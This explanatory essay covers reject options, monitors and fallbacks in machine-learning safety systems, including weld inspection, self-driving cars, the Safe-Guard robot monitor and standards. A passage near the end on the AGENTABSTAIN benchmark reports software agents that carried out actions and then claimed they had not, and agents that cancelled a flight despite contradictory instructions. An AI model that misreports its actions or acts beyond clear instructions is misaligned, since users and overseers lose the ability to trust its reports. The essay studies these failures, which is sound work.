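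Di Francesco and colleagues also allow for the small size of the test set. The network recognized all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but that does not prove it never misses one. Their statistical model puts the chance that the network will label such a weld as sound at about 1 in 64, which adds roughly £1,500 to the weld's expected cost. More testing could reduce this uncertainty, and they calculate that perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 welds with lack of penetration.

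Manual inspection performs so well partly because the analysis assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. This assumption sets a demanding standard for the network, but it also gives the hybrid method a perfect fallback. Each missed crack costs about £48,750, so if inspectors missed more than about 3.8% of cracked welds, manual inspection would lose its advantage over the network for those welds.

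In *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, Chen and Zeng start from a cost table in which the answer "unknown" means calling in a person. That answer costs 20 units for a good weld and 41 for a faulty one, while missing a fault costs 3,000 and classifying a good weld as faulty costs 30. The cost of "unknown" therefore depends on the true class, which must be estimated, so their method weights the two costs by the estimated probability of a fault.

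With these costs, calling in a person is the cheapest choice when the probability of a fault is between about 0.7% and 41%. If calling in a person costs ten times as much, it is never the cheapest choice, and the system should label a weld as faulty whenever that probability is above about 1%. A weld with a 5% chance of a fault would go to a person in the first case and be labeled as faulty in the second.

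A system with a fixed rejection rule cannot adjust when the cost of review changes. On one of the networks that Chen and Zeng tested, a classifier without a reject option cost an average of 7.49 units per weld. Conformal prediction with an "unknown" answer reduced this to 5.28 at the original review cost, but raised it to 17.12 when reviews cost ten times as much. A combined method, which used conformal prediction to find doubtful welds and then chose the lowest-cost action for each, cost 5.37 at the original review cost and 5.87 at the higher one.

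### Runs of rejections

Weld images are rejected nearly independently of one another, but a car's monitor often rejects several images in a row, as in fog. If the monitor rejects 5% of images independently, the probability that it rejects a given set of three consecutive images is 0.05³, or 0.000125. If it still rejects 5% of images overall, but a rejection is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.032, which is 256 times as high.

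The average rejection rate can be 5% in both cases. When rejections persist in this way, the monitor must reject only about 1.05% of the images that follow an accepted one, so there are fewer runs but each lasts longer. The average run is five images long, compared with 1.05 for independent rejections. A camera that takes ten images a second produces these results:

| | Independent rejections | Persistent rejections |
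|---|---|---|
| Rejected images per hour | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Runs per hour | 1,710 | 360 |
| Runs of at least 3 per hour | 4.3 | 230 |
| Runs of at least 10 per hour | About 1 in 300 million hours | 48 |

If the system can safely hold its last command for up to nine rejected images, the first car would almost never need another fallback, while the second would need one nearly every minute. Both cars have a 5% rejection rate, so a designer could not use that rate alone to predict how often each would need another fallback.

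Engineers can add up the expected losses from each step even when the steps depend on each other, as long as they know the correct loss for each one. Zhang and colleagues add up the expected harm over an agent's task this way, although its actions are related. Dependence still matters for a car because the tenth rejection in a row causes a much larger loss than a single one.

Some published models assume independence. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing taxiing system that, like the simulated Cessna, relies on TaxiNet. The paper replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network confuses one position with another. For example, the network correctly recognized the central range of headings in 67.5% of the images that showed it.

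Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that checks each image before the controller uses the network's estimate. The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images and rejected the other 17.9%. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. To calculate the risk on accepted images, they built a new confusion table from those images alone, which is the correct method for the accepted branch of the event tree.

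For the rejected branch, the model gives every new image the same 17.9% chance of rejection, whatever happened to the last one. Five rejections in a row would then occur in about 1 in 5,400 attempts to get a reading. If bad light made each rejection 80% likely to be followed by another, they would occur in about 1 in 14. In that case, the model would greatly underestimate how often the aircraft has to abort. The method can include this dependence if engineers measure it and add it to the model.

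### A Markov model with holding and stopping

Engineers can use a Markov model to account for both runs of rejections and the different dangers of each fallback. The model is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

Consider a small delivery robot on a pavement that makes one decision per second. It is in the normal state while it accepts its inputs. After a rejection it holds its last command, and if the problem persists it may stop and wait for help. The table gives the probability of each state one second later, along with an assumed chance of harm for each second that the robot spends in a state:

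| Current state | To normal | To holding | To stopped | Harm per 10 million seconds | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1 | 87.7% |
| Holding | 20% | 75% | 5% | 10 | 3.5% |
| Stopped | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2 | 8.8% |

The last column follows from the others because, in the long run, the robot must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let N, H and S be the shares of time in the normal, holding and stopped states. The robot enters holding at a rate of 0.01N and leaves it at a rate of 0.25H, so H = 0.04N. It enters the stopped state at a rate of 0.05H and leaves it at a rate of 0.02S, so S = 2.5H = 0.1N. The shares add up to 1, so N = 1/1.14, or 87.7%.

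The average risk is 0.877 × 1 + 0.035 × 10 + 0.088 × 2, or 1.40 harmful events per 10 million seconds. At 3,600 seconds per hour, this is 5.05 events per 10,000 hours, or about one every 1,980 hours. Holding accounts for 25% of the risk but only 3.5% of the time. If the same robot without a reject option caused 2 harmful events per 10 million seconds, its risk would be 7.2 events per 10,000 hours, so the reject option would reduce the hourly risk by 30%.

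The hourly figure can also be misleading. Suppose a stopped robot waits an average of 500 seconds for help instead of 50. It then spends 49% of its time stopped and 49% in the normal state. Its risk is 6.0 per 10,000 hours, which still looks better than 7.2. But the robot needs twice as long to do the same work, so its risk per 10,000 hours of normal operation is 12.2. By that measure, it is more dangerous than the robot without a reject option. A company that compares designs should therefore also calculate the risk per delivery or per kilometre.

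Converting a risk per decision to a risk per hour is valid only if each decision carries its own chance of harm. The classifier in the break-even example had a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision, which at ten decisions a second would multiply to 3.6 harmful events an hour. This calculation is usually wrong for images of the same road, because a car can correct an error in one image when it processes the next. Engineers should either count separate encounters, such as each approach to a junction, or estimate the risk per second in a given state, as in the robot example.

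Stopping can be dangerous too. With the original waiting time, the robot stops 6.3 times an hour. If one stop in 100,000 causes a pedestrian to fall over the robot, stopping adds 0.63 harmful events per 10,000 hours, an increase of about an eighth.

The model's main simplification is that the robot's chance of leaving the holding state is the same after one second as after twenty. A real system would have a fixed limit. To represent a limit of ten rejections, engineers would need ten holding states, each with its own chance of harm. The model could then also represent danger that grows every second, as it does for a car approaching an obstacle.

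### Rejected cases are harder

A monitor rejects inputs that are difficult for the classifier, and these are often difficult for the fallback too. Suppose engineers test a braking manoeuvre on ordinary journeys and find that it causes harm in 0.02% of uses. In the break-even example, this gives a total risk of 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the original risk. But if most rejections occur in fog, drivers behind the car also see poorly, and braking might cause harm in 0.3% of uses. The total risk is then 17 in 100,000, which is 70% higher than without a reject option.

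A human reviewer who correctly labels 99% of ordinary images may be right on only 85% of those that the monitor rejects. The risk formula requires the 85% figure because its average for the rejected branch covers only rejected inputs.

Harder cases can also strengthen the argument for rejecting. The break-even calculation assumed that 1% of errors cause harm, whatever the input. Errors on rejected images might be more dangerous, for example because those images often show people in unusual positions. If 5% of those errors caused harm, the break-even point would be 0.16 × 0.05, or 0.8%. Engineers therefore have to measure both the fallback and the action it replaces on the same rejected inputs.

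### One cause across a fleet

A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can make many vehicles reject inputs at the same time, as happened to Waymo when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help 1% of the time, so that on average 10 cars need help at once. If their problems are independent, the number rarely exceeds 20, so 20 remote assistants are usually enough. If a shared cause affects every car during the same 1% of the time, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 cars need help at once and 980 of them have to wait.

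When a shared problem makes many cars reject inputs at the same time, most of them have to wait for help, which raises the average loss per rejection if waiting is dangerous. Suppose a car causes harm in 0.01% of cases if it gets help immediately and in 1% if it has to wait. When problems are independent, nearly every car gets immediate help, so the average rate of harm is close to 0.01%. During a shared problem, only 2% of the cars get immediate help, so the average is 0.98%.

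Most fleets will have both kinds of problem. At the break-even point of 0.16%, the fleet can tolerate shared problems only if they cause less than about 15% of rejections. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. It is hard to estimate from ordinary operation because a fleet may run for months without a major shared problem and then have thousands of related rejections in one afternoon.

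A fleet-wide model should therefore treat each blackout as the unit of analysis and estimate how often one happens, how many cars it affects, how long they wait and what traffic they block. Adding up the risks of individual cars misses the effect on traffic, because ten stopped cars can block an ambulance that might have got past one.

### When the fallback changes the next input

A fallback affects what the system's sensors measure next. A moving car may drive past a confusing shadow within half a second, but a car that stops in front of it may keep rejecting the same scene.

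Recordings of normal driving do not show how a fallback action affects later rejections, because the car in the recording drove on. Suppose engineers run a monitor on such a recording and find that it rejects 5% of images, with an 80% chance that the image after a rejected one is also rejected. They then build a car that stops when the monitor rejects an image and drives on only after it accepts one. While the car is stationary, the chance that the next image is also rejected rises to 99.9%. If accepted images are still followed by a rejection 1.05% of the time, the long-run share of rejected images is 0.0105 / (0.0105 + 0.001), or about 91%, so the car spends most of its time stopped even though the monitor has not changed.

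A fallback that safely changes the view can break this cycle. If creeping forward reduced the chance of another rejection to 99%, the share of rejected images would fall to about 51%. That share would still be far too high for a useful car, but the average run of rejections would last 10 seconds instead of 100.

The fallback can also produce inputs that are rare or missing in the training data. If a car stops on a motorway, its cameras may record vehicles swerving around it or people walking towards it, scenes that are rare in training footage of moving traffic. The monitor may reject these images as novel, even if the problem that triggered the fallback has gone. Engineers therefore need to estimate transition probabilities from simulations or trials in which the car carries out its fallback.

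## What evidence shows that a system with a reject option is safer?

A low error rate on accepted inputs does not show that a system is safe, because it leaves out what happens after a rejection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and finds that most studies test whether a monitor raises an alarm, but not what the system does next.

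### Measuring the whole system

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing a system with and without a monitor. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and it is negative if the fallback does more harm than the errors it prevents. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Availability cost is the loss of useful service, such as time a car spends stopped when it could have driven on. All three measures include consequences over the rest of a trip, so a false alarm that ends the trip has a higher availability cost than one that delays it by a second.

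They tested a monitor in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the camera images and looked for objects that appeared implausibly suddenly. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
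|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on individual images, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with only minor drawbacks. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. The results differ so much partly because one false alarm ended the run. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1% of images, independently of one another, 89% of 220-image runs would contain at least one false alarm.

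False rejections can also reduce safety directly. In a second test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and it opened a parachute on the spot if the monitor rejected every candidate. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when each zone was judged separately, but only about a third when the measure was where the drone came down, because rejecting a good zone could leave the drone with a worse one.

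To show that a reject option makes a system safer, engineers therefore need to measure:

- how many wrong outputs the monitor accepts, and how many of those cause harm
- how many correct outputs it rejects
- how often each fallback starts, how long it lasts and how often it causes harm
- the total harm with and without the reject option, in the same situations

### Replaying rejected actions

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), a study of robot manipulation, measured nearly all of these. It added a monitor called Safe-Guard to a learned model that controls a robot. The model proposes an action chunk, a sequence of 16 commands, and predicts images of the result. Safe-Guard estimates the risk of a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, from these images, the current camera views and the commands. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the robot rejects the chunk and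 retreats towards the point where the last accepted chunk began. After three rejections in a row, it stops.

The researchers ran four tasks in a simulator, including stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. They used 80 trials in tidy scenes and 80 in scenes with random variations:

| Version | Hazardous trials, tidy scenes | Hazardous trials, varied scenes | Tasks completed, tidy scenes | Tasks completed, varied scenes |
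|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.3% | 27.5% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

A robot that retreats more often avoids some hazards whichever chunks it rejects, so this test compared Safe-Guard with a version that rejected chunks at random at the same rate. The random version prevented few hazards, so most of Safe-Guard's benefit came from choosing the right chunks. Some hazards remained even with a perfect detector because they began after an accepted chunk had ended. For example, an object could tip over after the robot had put it down.

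The simulator could restore the exact state before each rejection, so the researchers replayed all 208 rejected chunks to see what they would have done. Of these, 47 (23%) caused a hazard. The other 161 were false alarms, each of which triggered a retreat that lasted 1.4 seconds on average. The researchers also replayed 400 randomly chosen accepted chunks and found 2 hazardous ones. At that rate, the robot would have accepted about 18 hazardous chunks in total, so Safe-Guard caught roughly 70% of all hazardous chunks. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two hazardous chunks in the accepted sample.

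Lowering the threshold prevented more hazards but led to more retreats:

| Risk threshold | Chunks rejected | Hazardous trials | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold had diminishing returns. Going from 0.60 to 0.40 took about 13 extra rejections for each hazardous trial avoided, while going from 0.40 to 0.30 took about 42. A 1.4-second retreat is a minor delay for a robot arm, so the lowest threshold may still be the best of the three. The same tradeoff would be much worse for a car that brakes hard at every rejection.

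In a larger test, the researchers ran 400 varied scenes with and without the monitor and replayed every proposed chunk. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of 178 hazardous chunks (82%) and 520 of 9,758 safe ones (5.3%). The number of hazardous trials fell by 69, from 108 to 39. After a retreat, the robot often proposed a similar chunk again, so several rejections could relate to the same danger. Counting each of the 146 correct rejections as a prevented accident would have more than doubled the apparent benefit.

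Of the 39 remaining hazardous trials, 22 followed a missed rejection, 12 began after an accepted chunk had ended, 2 began during a retreat or stop, and 3 had an unclear cause. The fallback therefore started a hazard after 2 of 666 rejections, or about 0.3%. This is far below the break-even point of 22%, the share of rejected chunks that would have been hazardous. The smaller test recorded no hazards during retreats, but it included only 208 rejections, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% (at 95% confidence, assuming the retreats are independent).

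The benefit was smaller on four tasks that were missing from Safe-Guard's training data, where a retrained version reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3% and caught 61.5% of hazardous chunks. Safe-Guard also depends on the same video model that the robot uses to plan, so if the model cannot predict a hazard, the robot may propose the hazardous action and Safe-Guard may accept it.

### Why replay is hard outside simulation

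To see whether a rejected action would have been dangerous, engineers have to restore the position and speed of every relevant object and replay the action. They can do this exactly in a simulator, but not on a real road, because when a car brakes for an unidentified shape, other road users react and change the situation. Carrying out the rejected action on a real road could also injure someone.

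Engineers can reconstruct a real event in a simulator, as Volvo did for the Tempe crash. The result depends on assumptions about how people would have reacted. Reconstructions also cover only the events someone chose to reconstruct, which are more likely to be crashes than uneventful false alarms.

Shan and colleagues tested a real robot arm with and without the Safe-Guard monitor in the same 60 layouts, 20 for each of three kinds of hazard, such as a bottle in the arm's path. Two observers who did not know which version was running counted the hazards. With the monitor, hazardous runs fell from 43 of 60 to 6 of 60, and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44. In 60 further layouts without a hazard, the monitor raised 3 false alarms, while a simpler collision check based on a depth camera raised 9.

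This is good evidence that the monitor works when one of these hazards is present. It does not show how much harm the monitor would prevent per hour of work, because every test layout contained a hazard. In 200 ordinary trials with each version, the robot succeeded 148 times with Safe-Guard and 151 times without it, and retreated 0.4 times per trial. Safe-Guard also needed 258 human-checked examples from the real robot before these tests.

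Tests with matched layouts suit a robot arm at a table, where a toppled bottle does little damage. For cars and aircraft, engineers can stage some hazards on a test track with dummies, but not situations that nobody has thought of.

### Missed rejections by robots and software agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether vision-language models decline tasks they should not carry out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave such models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with a photograph of the scene. The correct response to every instruction was to decline it or ask a question. Some instructions named an object that was not in the scene, while others were impossible or ambiguous, such as a request to move "the wooden block" when there were several.

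The best model declined 39.0% of the instructions, and a model designed for robots declined 16.5%. On average, six models declined 41.3% of instructions when the object was missing but only 2.6% when the instruction was ambiguous. In the ambiguous cases, the models usually picked one of the possible objects and planned the movement. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding a written policy and examples of when to decline raised the share that the robot model declined from 18.2% to 93.6%.

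The benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should follow, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The improvement does not show that the robot became more useful or safer overall, because the better prompt may have greatly increased false rejections.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing software agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should carry out one and decline the other, for example because a single changed record contradicts the user's request. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

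The best of 17 models handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, and 13 scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The 19.4% failure rate on tasks they should have carried out includes unsuccessful attempts as well as needless refusals, so it is not a pure false rejection rate. The models were no more careful with tasks that changed data than with tasks that only required a report.

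In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it carried out the action and then claimed that it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A test based only on the agent's final message would count some of these runs as correct rejections, so Liu and colleagues also checked the record of the agent's actions. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent neither acted nor explained why it hadn't, so the user would not know that the task needed attention.

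Newer models than those in either benchmark also miss many hazards. Shan and colleagues asked ten models whether a proposed robot movement would cause a hazard within about a second. They tested 100 hazardous and 200 safe cases and scored each model by its average accuracy on the two groups, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, and the best of the ten scored 73.0%. Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, but unlike the general models, it had been trained on about 25,000 labelled examples. When given more information and one example of each kind of hazard, the best general model scored 81.0%.

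### Can monitoring in service validate a novelty detector?

All these tests use dangers the researchers already knew about. The National Academies warn that engineers cannot check a novelty detector's assumptions before deployment. Their warning mainly concerns the assumption that the training data vary in every way that will matter later.

This assumption can fail because neural networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. Suppose a network learns to tell cars from lorries by their size and shape. It may ignore colour and flashing lights, so a novelty detector that uses its internal features could treat a fire engine as an ordinary lorry. Engineers can hold back some unusual objects from training and measure how many the detector catches. They can also vary the number of unusual objects in training and extrapolate the trend. Both methods assume the collected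 objects resemble those the system will meet.

Monitoring in service works well only for novel inputs that the detector catches. The National Academies call for an "outer loop", in which the system detects novel inputs, engineers collect data about them, and the component learns to handle them. If the detector misses a novel input, the system records it as an ordinary accepted input, and the engineers get no signal to look at it.

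Crashes, near misses, complaints or disagreements with another sensor can still reveal missed inputs. In its recalls over construction zones, Waymo learned from situations its cars had handled wrongly, but only after the cars had exposed people to danger.

Engineers can also check a random sample of accepted inputs, as Shan and colleagues did with 400 accepted chunks. This can reveal common failures but is impractical for rare ones. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the sample sizes for the simplest case, in which reviewers find no errors. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted cases are wrong, they must check 299 independent cases. The number rises to 2,995 for 0.1% and to about three million for one in a million.

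Each round of retraining may improve the component, but it also makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Tan points out that a statistical guarantee applies only to a particular version of a model and a particular population of inputs, so engineers must recalibrate after a material change to either.

Monitoring a system in service is a good way to reduce frequent, minor errors, but the first useful evidence of a rare, severe error may be a serious accident. A company can limit this risk by first running the system at low speeds or in a small area, where a missed rejection is less likely to cause serious harm.

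### What standards ask for

Safety standards address this uncertainty by requiring manufacturers to justify their design as well as test it. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, both before and after the vehicle goes on sale. They can design the system to restrict a function or hand over control when the function reaches its limits, so a monitor and its fallback can both help reduce the risk.

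ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It calls for an assurance argument, which links each safety requirement to the evidence that the component meets it. It also covers safety during operation.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to the National Academies, evidence and logical reasoning must support every claim in such a case. For a self-driving car with a reject option, one claim might be that it can reach a minimal risk condition after any rejection, including one in fog.

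The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on AI. According to Tan's summary, the 2024 edition classifies systems by how they divide functions and authority between people and AI, and sets out a process for assuring the quality of learning.

EASA also expects developers to define a component's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows why a monitor for these conditions is not enough. The system in the paper detects runways in images taken during landing. One monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within set limits, but it cannot detect fog or a blurred lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position. The system adds a second monitor that examines the image and a third that examines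 the network's internal signals.

These documents set out what manufacturers should define, analyse and justify, but each manufacturer must make its own case that its rate of missed rejections is acceptable. Compliance therefore does not show how much safer the reject option makes a system.

### Separate evidence for the fallback

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, concerns AI systems that produce engineering work such as computer-aided designs, not systems that control vehicles, but its treatment of fallbacks is still useful here. A gate accepts or rejects each design, and a rejected design goes to a fallback such as a human engineer. Tan notes that rejection does not ensure that the fallback will produce a result, or that the result will be correct. Developers must therefore show separately that the fallback is available and works well enough.

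Tan also derives a condition for when such a process is at least as good as the one it replaces. If the fallback does as well on rejected cases as the old process would have done, the share of correct results rises by at least

P(accept) × (q − η − γ)

Here q is the old process's error rate on the cases the gate accepts, η is the share of accepted designs that fail the formal specification, and γ is the share that meet the specification but not the real requirement.

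If the gate accepts 80% of designs, with q = 3%, η = 1% and γ = 0.5%, the improvement is at least 0.8 × (3 − 1 − 0.5) = 1.2 percentage points. If the gate accepts mainly easy cases, on which the old process was wrong only 1% of the time, the lower bound falls to −0.4 points and an improvement is no longer guaranteed. A comparison that used the old process's overall error rate, rather than its error rate on the accepted cases, would not show this.

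The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the fallback. If the fallback is correct 10 percentage points less often than the old process on the 20% of cases the gate rejects, overall accuracy is 2 points lower. The guaranteed gain of 1.2 points then becomes a possible loss of 0.8 points, even though the gate and its error rate on accepted designs are unchanged.

Tan tried the framework on the analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt, so the trial did not test the fallback for a rejected design. Ordinary use of a reliable car or aircraft may likewise seldom trigger its fallback, so developers have to trigger it deliberately, in the conditions where rejections are most likely, to find out whether it works.
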